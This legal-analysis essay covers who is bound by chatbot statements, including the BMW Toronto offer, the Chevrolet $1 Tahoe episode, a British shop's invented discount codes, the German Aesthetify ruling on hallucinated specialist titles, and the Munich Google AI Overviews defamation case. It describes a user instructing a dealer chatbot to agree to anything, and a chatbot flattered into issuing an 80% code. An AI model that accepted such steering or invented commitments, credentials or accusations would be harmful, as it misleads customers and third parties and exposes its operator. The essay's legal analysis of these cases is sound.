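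Giacomelli's position is weaker than the press coverage suggests. The Air Canada ruling, which Jalopnik cites as proof that Canadian law supports him, compensated Moffatt for a careless statement and did not enforce a promise. Giacomelli learned of the error within moments, apparently before he had spent anything or turned another buyer away, so a claim for misrepresentation would have brought him little or nothing.

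If Giacomelli had simply replied "I accept" to the first message, he would have had a much better case. The dealer would then have needed to show either that Quinn had no authority to commit it or that Giacomelli knew the price was a mistake.

### What a customer can assume about a chatbot's authority

Quinn's apparent authority would depend on what the dealer's conduct led customers to believe. BMW Toronto gave the chatbot a human first name and the dealership's name, and used it to answer people who wanted to sell their cars. A customer who asks that chatbot for a price and gets one has good reason to think the dealer will honour it. Giacomelli could not see the dealer's internal rule that Quinn should only relay offers from staff. Similar undisclosed limits did not protect Edison's record company against claims by singers its agent had hired.

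The rule would also have been a poor defence because Quinn was allowed to communicate offers, and a customer cannot tell an offer that staff approved from one that the software garbled. The dealer's real complaint was that the number was wrong, which is an argument about mistake.

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on a law journal's website, Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should bind businesses to what their customer-service chatbots promise. She writes that customers use a branded interface in an official channel and cannot tell authorised promises from unauthorised ones, while the business can monitor and improve the chatbot. She would give standard disclaimers no effect because they would defeat the reliance that the doctrine protects.

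Her argument is persuasive against a general warning that answers may contain errors, which doesn't help a customer judge any particular answer. It is less persuasive against a notice in the chat that every price needs a named manager's confirmation. Such a notice is part of the conduct on which the customer's belief has to rest, and a customer who has read it can hardly believe that the chatbot's price is final. Tanya Walker, a Toronto litigation lawyer quoted by Jalopnik, considers a bot to be "just like an employee", but employees have visible limits too, and customers don't assume that everyone who works for a car dealer can buy cars on its behalf.

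Giacomelli probably benefited from taking Quinn for a person, since he would have assumed that a person had looked at the figure. Disclosing that Quinn was software would not by itself have changed much, because people routinely accept prices from checkout systems and ticket machines that no human has confirmed.

### Users who steered the chatbot

Unlike Giacomelli's, the best-known chatbot bargain, a new Chevrolet for one dollar, was obtained entirely through tricks. In 2023 the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, had a chat window labelled "powered by ChatGPT". Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that a software engineer who was looking at cars got the chatbot to write a computer program and posted the screenshots, which many people then imitated.

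Chris Bakke instructed a GM dealer's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer with "no takesies backsies". He then wrote that he needed a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, and that his maximum budget was one dollar. The chatbot replied that it was a deal and added the phrase he had dictated, according to GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023).

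The evidence for this is decent but incomplete. Bakke posted the exchange himself. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* could not reproduce such behaviour about a day later, because someone had largely locked the chatbot down by then. Aharon Horwitz, head of the supplier Fullpath, confirmed that the chatbot was his company's and that users had spent hours goading it, mostly without success. Business Insider read some of the logs and found many refusals, but did not report finding the Tahoe conversation. Fullpath shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site. Bakke was joking, and nobody seems to have demanded the car.

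Bakke would have lost if he had sued, because courts do not treat an obvious joke as an offer. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a New York federal court rejected a claim to a military jet that a television advertisement had jokingly listed as a prize for collecting Pepsi points. Bakke also had no argument from apparent authority, because he supplied the words "legally binding offer" himself, and any belief he formed on reading them could not be traced to the dealer.

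A British dispute from February 2026 is legally closer, but its facts are far less certain. Hinojosa traces it to one anonymous post on a Reddit legal advice forum, whose author claimed to own a small online business. According to the post, a customer spent about an hour with the shop's chatbot, which answered questions outside working hours. The customer tested its arithmetic, admired the results and then asked about percentages off a hypothetical order. The chatbot produced a code for a 25% discount and later one for 80%, inventing both the discounts and the codes.

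The checkout rejected the code, but the customer placed an order for more than £8,000, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. King of Computer Media's *UK E-commerce Giant Faces Legal Battle* (2026) adds that the customer threatened to go to the small claims court and that the owner expected to lose thousands of pounds by honouring the discount. Its title calls the shop a "giant", although it is a small business. Neither the shop nor the customer has been publicly named, and no outsider has published the chat, so the story is best treated as a realistic hypothetical.

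On the reported facts, the shop has the better case. English courts normally treat goods on display as an invitation to customers to make offers, so the order was the customer's offer and there was no contract until the shop accepted it. Taking the deposit could count as acceptance, but it is unlikely to count as acceptance of a price that the checkout had just refused. The customer would do better to argue that the chatbot's code was itself an offer, which anyone could accept by placing an order with it. That argument depends on whether the chatbot had apparent authority to grant discounts.

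The two codes might lead to different results here. Shops regularly hand out discount codes, often through customer service. A customer who opened the chat by asking about offers, received a 25% code and ordered at once could reasonably believe that the shop had authorised it. That belief is much less reasonable for a customer who spent an hour flattering the chatbot to get 80% off, especially after the code has failed. Hinojosa, who wants courts to hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, also thinks the customer's conduct makes this dispute more straightforward.

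Contract law has no general rule against steering a chatbot. Customers may haggle with software as they may with people, and Giacomelli's higher bid was ordinary haggling. Steering matters mainly as evidence of what the user believed. The more of the promise users supplied themselves, and the harder they worked to extract it, the harder it is for them to claim they honestly and reasonably believed the business meant it.

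A user who gets a discount by falsely claiming to be a nurse or the shop's manager, however, has made a misrepresentation, and the business can normally undo the resulting contract. The user may also have committed a crime. England's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, whether or not a human receives them. The British customer reportedly made no such false claim.

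Even if a business was careless to give a chatbot control over prices, a customer could not reasonably believe that it was selling a car for one dollar. The carelessness might support a claim by a customer who was genuinely misled, who could fairly argue that businesses know how easily these systems are persuaded. Horwitz told Business Insider that anyone who wants a chatbot to do silly tricks can make it do them. Desai and Riedl note that when the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in 2025, Claude sold items at a loss and fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes.

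### When the price is too good to be true

A seller who makes an offer by mistake can escape the contract if the buyer knew about the mistake when accepting. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), English merchants offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per skin. There were about three skins to a pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The earlier negotiations had used prices per skin, as was the custom of the trade. The judge concluded that the buyer could not reasonably have believed the offer was genuine, so the sellers did not have to deliver.

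The Singapore Court of Appeal applied the same principle to an online shop in the *Digilandmall.com* case of 2005. The shop had listed a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The court found that the buyers had known of the error. It later set out two versions of the doctrine in *Quoine*. At common law, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about one of its terms. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. In equity, the body of rules that lets judges soften the common law, a court can set the contract aside if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake and the party taking advantage of it behaved unconscionably in doing so. English judges doubt that the equitable version exists, while Canadian courts have been more willing to help a party whose mistake the other side ought to have noticed.

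| Dispute | Mistaken price | Ordinary price | Did the mistake undo the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare skins (1939) | About a third of the intended price | Same figure per skin instead of per pound | Yes |
| Printers (2005) | S$66 | S$3,854 | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency trades (2020) | 10 bitcoin per ether | About 0.04 bitcoin per ether | No |
| BMW Toronto (2026) | C$27,162.79 | About C$20,000 | No ruling |
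| British online shop (2026) | 80% off | Full price | No ruling |
| Chevrolet Tahoe (2023) | $1 | Tens of thousands of dollars | No ruling |

The BMW price was only about 36% above what the dealer wanted to pay. Used-car values vary, sellers often don't know them, and a dealer might pay extra to win a customer's next purchase. The best evidence of a mistake is that the offer matched the loan balance to the cent. Someone in the trade might have guessed what had happened, but an owner who wanted to be rid of the car and the loan would think the offer was designed for that purpose. If Giacomelli had accepted straight away, the dealer would probably have had to pay.

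In the case of the 80% discount, the shop could cite both the price and how the customer obtained it. An 80% discount on a single clearance item might not have made anyone suspicious, but the same discount on an £8,000 order from a small business should have.

### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract

In all these disputes a human customer read the price before agreeing to it, so a court can ask what that person knew. In *Quoine*, no human read the price before the trade. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed most of the standing buy and sell orders on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match, so the program lost access to outside prices and the exchange was left with fewer orders. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two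 customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from the software of a trading firm, B2C2, which offered ether at 10 bitcoin each when the market rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known.

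Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. If that ruled out a claim of mistake, anyone could avoid the law of mistake by trading through software. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to profit from it. They considered his state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The later part of that period matters because a person might write a program innocently, discover that it is exploiting someone's error and leave it running.

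Boonen passed this test. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price to keep the software working when it found no other orders to copy, and to protect the firm if a trade did happen in those conditions, which he thought unlikely. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an e-mail headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this inconsistent with a plan to exploit the failure. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had made no mistake about the terms of the contracts. A false assumption of that kind does not undo a contract at common law.

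Four of the five judges formed that majority (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades, because any reasonable trader who learned of those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. The majority thought this approach artificial. The parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without bargaining for a right to review the results, so the court would not give them one afterwards.

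That last point could help a customer when a chatbot offers a good price. A business that lets software conclude deals, and keeps no right to confirm them, has a weak argument for reconsidering them later. But *Quoine* would not remove the dealer's defence of mistake in a case like BMW Toronto's. The trading programs in *Quoine* worked as their programmers intended, whereas Quinn was supposed to relay the dealer's price and sent the loan balance instead. That is a mistake about the price itself, and the dealer could rely on it against a customer who had noticed the error.

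Whose knowledge counts will matter more if customers send software to do the buying. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership on personal AI agents that can make purchases. Suppose such an agent had found the S$66 printer and ordered a hundred before its user looked at the screen. If the user had told it to look for pricing errors, the majority's test would count against him. It would also count against him if he learned of the error while the agent was buying and let it continue. If he had only asked for a hundred cheap printers, he would not have known of the error, and the engineers who trained the model would never have heard of the shop.

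The majority tied its test to *deterministic* programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so one can infer from the output what the programmer had in mind. Nobody chooses a language model's answers in that way. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, raises the question of whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time. Mance's approach seems to suit language models better because it requires only a judgment about how the price would have looked to a reasonable person, whether or not anyone foresaw the transaction. But it creates uncertainty for traders who accept unusual prices in good faith.

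### Whether the law should call the software an agent

Scholars and commentators disagree about whether courts should use agency law for these disputes. Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and "should be treated by the law as such". A company has to perform contracts that a human agent signs in its name. If using software freed companies from that duty, they say, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI even where the AI did the job worse. Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI may become unprofitable under this rule, and they don't regard this as a loss.

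Desai and Riedl also want to keep companies responsible but would use agency law "only by analogy", because they fear that treating software as a human agent will lead to legal personhood and "liability shields". Schneier and Sanders do not propose personhood, and a court could bind a business through apparent authority without it. Hinojosa makes the same point about her own proposal. Calling the chatbot an agent could still help a business avoid liability, however, because the business can then argue that the agent exceeded its authority, and the customer has to prove that it appeared to have enough. Shadbolt's remark that the dealer never programmed Quinn to negotiate contracts is an argument of this type, and it would carry little weight if the court treated the chatbot as the dealer's tool.

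Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, uses agency law as a guide to the problems that AI agents create. According to Desai and Riedl's summary, his *Governing AI Agents* compares human and software agents on matters such as how hard they are to monitor and what information they have that their users lack. He concludes that the usual legal mechanisms for controlling human agents have no simple equivalents for software. Desai and Riedl agree with that conclusion but object that Kolt concentrates on harm to the person using the agent and leaves out the protection of third parties, which is the part of agency law that matters to a customer with a worthless discount code. They also find his remedies, which rest on broad ideas of inclusivity, visibility and liability, too vague for engineers to act on.

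Their own proposal relies partly on technical limits. AI agents usually act through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other, and a business can decide which requests its systems accept. The British shop apparently had such a limit, since its checkout would not take a code the chatbot had invented, but this did not stop the chatbot from promising the discount. A shop that wants to avoid the argument altogether also has to control what its chatbot tells people. For car dealers, Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) recommends letting AI answer routine questions and book appointments with little oversight, but requiring human approval before it makes a binding purchase offer.

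Some businesses pay for their AI's errors. Desai and Riedl cite a *New York Times* profile of an entrepreneur who built a $1.8 billion company with AI tools, including one for customer service. When the software misquoted prices, he honoured them and kept testing it to prevent more mistakes.

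## A German clinic's chatbot that invented medical titles

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic medical treatments, to stop making three false statements that its website chatbot had displayed. A consumer association brought the case, and no patient took part. A German consumer association can sue over a chatbot's false answer without showing a financial loss or a contract, one of which a customer would usually have to show. The Air Canada tribunal had treated a chatbot's answers as the airline's own in only a few sentences, but the Hamm court dealt with the objections to doing so one by one.

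### Three questions and a warning letter

Aesthetify's treatments include laser therapy and injections of Botox and hyaluronic acid, according to the law firm Härting. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and publicly call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that they star in a reality show, *The Beauty Docs*. Neither man is a *Facharzt*, the German title for a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed an examination.

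The chatbot answered visitors' questions and offered to book appointments. On 3 April 2025 someone asked it whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. Asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. Asked whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. Only the first of these three titles exists, though its exact name varies between regional medical chambers. The chatbot ended every answer by asking whether the visitor would like to make an appointment.

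A week later the consumer association for North Rhine-Westphalia sent Aesthetify an *Abmahnung*, the warning letter that German claimants normally send before suing over an unfair practice. It asked for €260 in costs and a signed undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements ever appeared again. The two sides were already in dispute over before-and-after pictures of nose and chin injections, and the association won that case in July 2025 in the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court (BRANDI, *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig*, 2025).

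Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as the letter arrived and then had it altered in two ways. Its prompt, the standing text that a language model receives along with each question, gained an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt". A filter then suppressed that word in the finished answers. These changes stopped the false statements, but they also kept the chatbot from using the title for doctors who really were specialists, and the company's website had at some point advertised such doctors on its staff.

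In a letter of 23 April the company admitted that the answers were wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight. It did not sign the undertaking or pay the €260. The association sued after a second deadline passed.

Nobody established why the chatbot gave these answers. Aesthetify said that its supplier, Curia Consulting, had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the directors. The association could not check this and did not accept it, and the court did not need to decide. If the company was right, the chatbot hallucinated in the same way as the sofa shop's, giving a wrong answer from correct documents. The software may have found passages about specialists on the staff and attached their title to the two men named in the question.

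### Why no patient had to come forward

The association relied on Germany's Act against Unfair Competition. Section 5 prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it expressly covers deceptive statements about a trader's qualifications. The Injunctions Act allows registered associations to demand that a business stop breaking consumer protection laws. Härting explains that these cases start in a higher regional court, which mostly hears appeals. The dispute over three chat messages therefore went directly to that court.

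The associations' power has limits. According to Beckmann (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Brandenburg rejected one association's claim on 29 September 2026 because it relied on a ban on discrimination, which the judges did not regard as a consumer protection law. The ban on misleading practices clearly is one, so Aesthetify could not raise that objection.

The German rules implement the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive defines a commercial practice broadly, as any act, omission, course of conduct or representation by a trader that is directly connected with promoting or selling something to consumers. A practice is misleading if it contains false information or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to affect a "transactional decision". The EU's Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that even the decision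 to enter a shop is a transactional decision, so booking an appointment at a clinic must be one too. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to let courts stop misleading practices without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

The Court of Justice applied these rules to a single wrong answer in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for the period covered by his bill. Relying on that date, he cancelled his contract and paid two providers for a few days. The court held that giving false information to one consumer is enough for a misleading practice, even though the company had made an honest mistake and the customer could have found the right date himself. An AI agent's answer is also typically a statement to one person, so a deployer can't defend a false one by pointing out that the agent gave everyone else correct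 answers.

The association therefore had to prove what the chatbot had displayed, that it was false, and that an average patient might have acted on it. Aesthetify conceded the first two points. The judgment does not record who typed the questions, but this makes no difference because the test concerns the likely effect on an average patient. An association employee can gather this kind of evidence in a few minutes by questioning the chatbot.

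A patient who wanted compensation would have a harder case. Since 2022, German law has let consumers claim damages from businesses that mislead them, but only if the business acted intentionally or negligently. The patient would also have to show that she chose Aesthetify because of the invented title and that this left her worse off.

### Why the answers were the company's own conduct

Aesthetify's main defence was that the chatbot's statements were not the company's conduct, because the chatbot generated answers autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human controlled or decided what it said in each one. The company also argued that nobody could tell whether the error came from the wording of the question, bad training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these.

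The court found that the answers were plainly connected with selling treatments. It read "conduct" in the statute broadly enough to include acting through technical means. Aesthetify operated the chatbot and had decisive influence over how it communicated with the public, which the court considered proven by how easily the company had got it changed. Even if nobody at Aesthetify was involved in individual answers, the company could set the chatbot's limits and had done so. The court therefore considered the chatbot a technical tool that the company sufficiently controlled.

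The Hamm court cited a 2021 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice to support the proposition that software can carry out a business's own acts. That case concerned a legal publisher's online generator of legal documents. As *Ist ein digitaler Vertragsdokumentengenerator zulässig?* (2021) describes it, customers answered mostly multiple-choice questions and the software assembled a draft contract from stored blocks of text. The publisher won because the generator did not provide a legal service of the kind that German law reserves to qualified people. Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021), a statement from the Hamburg bar, gives the reason that the software did not act in any particular customer's affairs. The Hamm judges needed only an earlier step in the Federal Court's reasoning, which treated the documents as the publisher's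 work even though no employee was involved in producing any of them.

They used it to answer the *black-box* argument that outsiders cannot trace how a language model arrives at a particular answer. No human decided to issue any particular contract in the 2021 case either, but in both cases people had decided to put the software into service in a particular form, and the court considered that enough.

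The court acknowledged an obvious weakness in the analogy. People had written every clause the document generator could use, but nobody at Aesthetify or Curia wrote the words "specialists in aesthetic treatments". The court replied that the generator also handled each request without human help and that the chatbot, too, drew on material supplied to it. The first point is sound, but the second is less convincing because, on Aesthetify's account, the supplied material was correct and the false titles came from somewhere else. The 2021 case also arose under a different statute with a different purpose. The company's control over the chatbot supports the result better than the precedent does.

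The court adopted a rule from the leading German commentaries on unfair competition law. Under this rule, what an AI system tells people is the operator's commercial practice because the operator starts the system and has sufficient influence over it. The court added that this fits the directive's broad definition of a commercial practice. Its reasoning is close to DeMott's comparison of a program with a typewriter, but it did not use agency law.

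### Why it mattered that the chatbot was not a third party

Aesthetify's next argument would have changed the standard of liability. Under German law, a business that gives others the opportunity to break the rules must take reasonable precautions against this. The usual example is an online marketplace such as eBay, whose sellers may offer unlawful goods. It is liable only if it fails to do what can reasonably be expected of it, which often means acting once it learns of a violation. Aesthetify argued that it had no duty to prevent the false answers because it could not have foreseen them, and that it had acted as soon as it heard of them.

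The court rejected the comparison with a marketplace. A marketplace is responsible for what its sellers do, but Aesthetify had committed the violation itself, because the chatbot was not a separate person whose wrongdoing the company had failed to prevent. Aesthetify's diligence was therefore irrelevant to whether it had to stop.

The company also cited a 2013 Federal Court ruling on Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested the words "Scientology" and "fraud" to people who searched for a businessman's name. The court ruled that Google was liable only if it had breached its duty to check. The Hamm judges replied that the doctrine behind that ruling, which covers people who contribute to an interference with someone's rights, no longer applies to violations of unfair competition law.

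The German lawyer Marian Klingebiel, whose account of the ruling appears in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), concludes that correct programming is no defence and that a business that uses a chatbot on its website bears the risk of hallucination, at least under unfair competition law. Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a similar result under their own statute.

The requirement of "sufficient influence" might still leave some room for argument. A small shop may rent a chatbot whose prompt and filters only the supplier can change. Its owner could say that he had no control over the answers. He would probably lose in Germany, because he chose to put the chatbot on his website and can take it down. Under the Act against Unfair Competition a business is also answerable for violations by contractors working for it, and the Hamm court applied this rule to Curia's programming. (Whether a deployer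 can recover its loss from the supplier is a separate matter.)

### What a repair proves

The court's main evidence that Aesthetify controlled its chatbot was that the company fixed it quickly after a complaint. This is uncomfortable, because a responsible company should do that. If businesses expect such repairs to be used against them, some may hesitate to fix their chatbots during a dispute.

American law addresses this worry in Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars a claimant from using later safety measures to prove negligence. The rule allows such evidence for other purposes, including proof that the defendant had control or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes these things. Aesthetify disputed its control, so an American judge could probably have admitted the repair as evidence on that point. Using it to show that the company had been careless before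 the complaint would be much harder.

The deterrent effect is likely to be small in Germany. A company that left its chatbot unchanged would go on making false statements, and a court would probably not believe that it couldn't change them. The association could also have shown most of what the repair proved in another way, for example by pointing to the prompt and documents that the company had supplied.

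Fixing one known error, however, is much easier than preventing errors nobody has noticed yet. Aesthetify could block the word "Facharzt" because the association had told it which word was causing trouble. This shows that the company could steer the chatbot on a subject it had identified, but not that it could have made every answer true. The main line of reasoning did not depend on its being able to do so.

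### The question the company should have expected

The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if it had owed only a duty of care. The result didn't depend on this reasoning, but it is the closest any of these rulings comes to describing how to deploy a chatbot carefully. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found the airline negligent without examining how it had built or tested its chatbot.

According to the Hamm court, the precautions a business must take depend on how likely a violation is and how important the threatened interest is, weighed against the business's economic interest and the effort of preventing the violation. Both sets of factors counted against Aesthetify.

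The court reasoned that people considering a cosmetic procedure have a strong interest in the doctor's qualifications, especially after years of media reports about botched treatments. Aesthetify knew this, because its website advertised its other doctors' specialist titles. (The company denied that in its first reply to the claim and admitted it eight days before the hearing.) Courts also hold businesses to particularly strict standards in matters of health. A conscientious company would therefore have expected visitors to ask the chatbot about specialist titles, and should have foreseen that it might hallucinate an answer about the two directors, who were well known and had no such titles.

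The repair had taken little effort, so the court held that Aesthetify should have made the same change before launching the chatbot. Here the judgment comes closest to hindsight, because a filter that is easy to add afterwards may have been hard to identify in advance. The court avoided this problem by arguing separately that this particular question was obvious. That seems right for a question to a clinic's chatbot about the qualifications of the clinic's most famous doctors, but the argument would be much weaker for an obscure question that no customer had asked before.

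Härting warns that it is virtually impossible to foresee every response when setting up an AI assistant, so a deployer may first learn of a violation from the faulty answer. Under the court's fallback reasoning, however, a deployer only has to list the questions that customers are likely to ask and that matter to their decisions, and make sure the chatbot answers those correctly or declines to answer. For a clinic, the list would probably include questions about qualifications, risks and prices.

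The court did not decide how to treat a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question. It found the three questions in this case neither slanted nor suggestive. The second did assume that the two men held some specialist title, but the chatbot had just told the visitor that they did. If a user had instructed the chatbot to call the directors professors of surgery, as Chris Bakke instructed the Chevrolet chatbot to agree with everything, it would be hard to argue that the answer was likely to deceive an average patient. Associations that test chatbots will presumably keep their questions neutral.

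### Whether patients know that chatbots make mistakes

Aesthetify's last substantive defence was that the false titles could not have influenced anyone's decision. It argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct.

The court held that no such general knowledge exists. In its view, many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that if customers distrusted chatbots, the company would surely not have installed one to talk to them. Schneier and Sanders report that a Munich court rejected a similar defence from Google later the same month.

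The statement about trust in machines is the weakest part of the judgment. The court cited no survey to support it, and it may become less true as more people notice chatbots making errors. German judges who belong to an advertisement's audience may use their own experience to assess how consumers understand it, but an opinion about how people regard machines in general goes somewhat beyond that.

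The argument about the company's own choice is stronger. It isn't conclusive, since a clinic could install a chatbot mainly to take bookings, but this one also answered questions about the doctors and followed each answer with an invitation to book. The result would probably be the same even if most patients knew that chatbots sometimes fail. A patient can reasonably assume that a clinic's own chatbot has the right information about who works there, just as Moffatt could assume that an airline's chatbot was right about its fares. The correct profiles don't help the company much either, because the Court of Justice considered a consumer's chance to find the truth elsewhere irrelevant in *UPC Magyarország*.

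Aesthetify's defence relied on people's general knowledge of AI, not on a warning in the chat window. A prominent notice telling patients to confirm all medical qualifications with the practice would be a somewhat better defence. Such a notice would still be odd, because the clinic could simply have given the chatbot the correct qualifications.

After attributing the answers to Aesthetify, the court readily found them misleading. The Federal Court had already held in 2021 that ordinary consumers understand Facharzt to mean a doctor who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination. German courts are strict about such claims in any medium, and a printed brochure containing the chatbot's three answers would have been just as unlawful. In a medical association's journal, Eibl and Schulenburg (2026) discuss two other recent appellate rulings on how doctors present their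 qualifications, one of them about the description "doctor for aesthetic medicine".

### The injunction and the appeal

The court issued an injunction against Aesthetify despite the repair. In German law, a single violation creates a presumption that the business will repeat it, and normally only an undertaking backed by a penalty removes that presumption. A technical repair is not normally enough because the company can undo it the next day. The court did not explain why Aesthetify refused to sign an undertaking. The company may have been reluctant to agree to a penalty for future mistakes by software it could not fully predict.

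The court prohibited the company from using any of the three titles to describe its directors to consumers, though it may use the first if they complete the training. Each culpable breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, which would go to the state, not the association. That is the usual statutory maximum in German injunctions and doesn't indicate what a court would impose for a single chat message. If the company did not pay, a court could order its managing directors detained instead. Aesthetify also has to pay the €260 with interest and the costs of the lawsuit.

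The company was the only defendant, but several accounts wrongly report that the court held the two doctors liable. The OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, makes this mistake in its title, and DLA Piper makes it too. Under German case law, a managing director is personally liable for a company's unfair practices only if he took part in them or had a special duty to prevent them, and the association did not ask the court to decide whether either condition was met.

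DLA Piper also suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies "strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. That is accurate for an order to stop, which requires no fault, but not for the fines, which require a culpable breach of the order, or for damages to consumers.

The culpability requirement gives Aesthetify a reason to keep checking its chatbot. German injunctions also cover statements that are the same in substance as the prohibited one, and a filter for one German word would miss "board-certified plastic surgeon" in a reply to an English-speaking patient. If the chatbot made such a statement, Aesthetify would have to explain what it had done to prevent it. Its explanation would be weak if it had only installed a filter in April 2025 and never tested it since.

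The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raises new legal questions about attributing a chatbot's false information, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). CMS lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026, and DLA Piper described the case that month as still on appeal. In November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a report on the risks for insurance brokers, still cited the Hamm ruling as the authority on attribution.

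The Federal Court could uphold the order without accepting all of the reasoning, because the fallback argument leads to the same result. If the court is unsure whether an AI system's unplanned statement counts as a trader's commercial practice under the directive, it must refer that question to the Court of Justice, whose answer would bind courts throughout the EU.

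## False statements about other people: Google, OpenAI and xAI in court

Aesthetify's chatbot gave false information about the company that ran it. An AI system can also make false statements about outsiders. These people have often never used the system and may first hear of the statement from a worried customer. They have no contract with the operator and did not rely on the statement, so they have to sue for defamation or its local equivalent. The main cases so far are against Google, OpenAI and xAI, but much of the reasoning also applies to a shop's chatbot.

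On 28 May 2026, sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop displaying a series of damaging claims about two publishing companies. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its ordinary search results.

### How a publisher became a scam

One of the companies sells the books and magazines of twelve publishing brands through an online shop. The other, GeraMond, belongs to the first and publishes mainly on technology and history. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam, to the shop's name. Searching for that combination in January 2026 twice produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". One also described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Together, the two texts listed subscription traps, bills for services after phone calls that never took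 place, and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do.

The first source cited was a law firm's article warning about a different business, and the article did not mention the publishers. Google's software had apparently retrieved it as relevant to the search and then merged it with material about the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by e-mail on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced much the same claims. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The overviews later changed, and some then included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

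### Why the text was Google's own statement

Under German law, a person whose reputation suffers from an unlawful statement can, without proving fault, demand that whoever made it stop. Someone who only helped spread another person's statement has weaker duties. Google argued that it was merely displaying information from other people's websites.

The court rejected this for two reasons. First, the overview was an answer with its own wording and structure. It opened by confirming the suspicion, sorted the material under headings that no linked page used, and ended with recommendations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of two rulings on AI Overviews, quotes the overview's advice to be "extremely cautious" in dealing with the company. The court attributed the answer to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party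 with any influence over its algorithms.

The court put more weight on its second reason, which was that none of the linked pages contained the overview's claims that the publishers were connected with the other firms and switched between those names. Google could therefore hardly have been passing on a third party's statement.

The second reason is harder to dispute. A faithful summary of three web pages also has its own wording, but its claims are still other people's. In LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days later, a perfume company objected to AI texts that named its brands while directing users to sellers of cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz reports that the Berlin judges did not treat this as Google's own use of the brands, partly because the texts only reflected the linked search results. But that was a trade mark case, and the test was whether Google had used the brands to promote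 its own goods or services, so it doesn't settle whether Google is liable for an accurate summary of someone else's libel.

Some of the complaints in the overview, for example that the publishers ignored written enquiries, may have come from customer reviews. The Munich court held that Google had adopted those claims by writing its own statements based on them.

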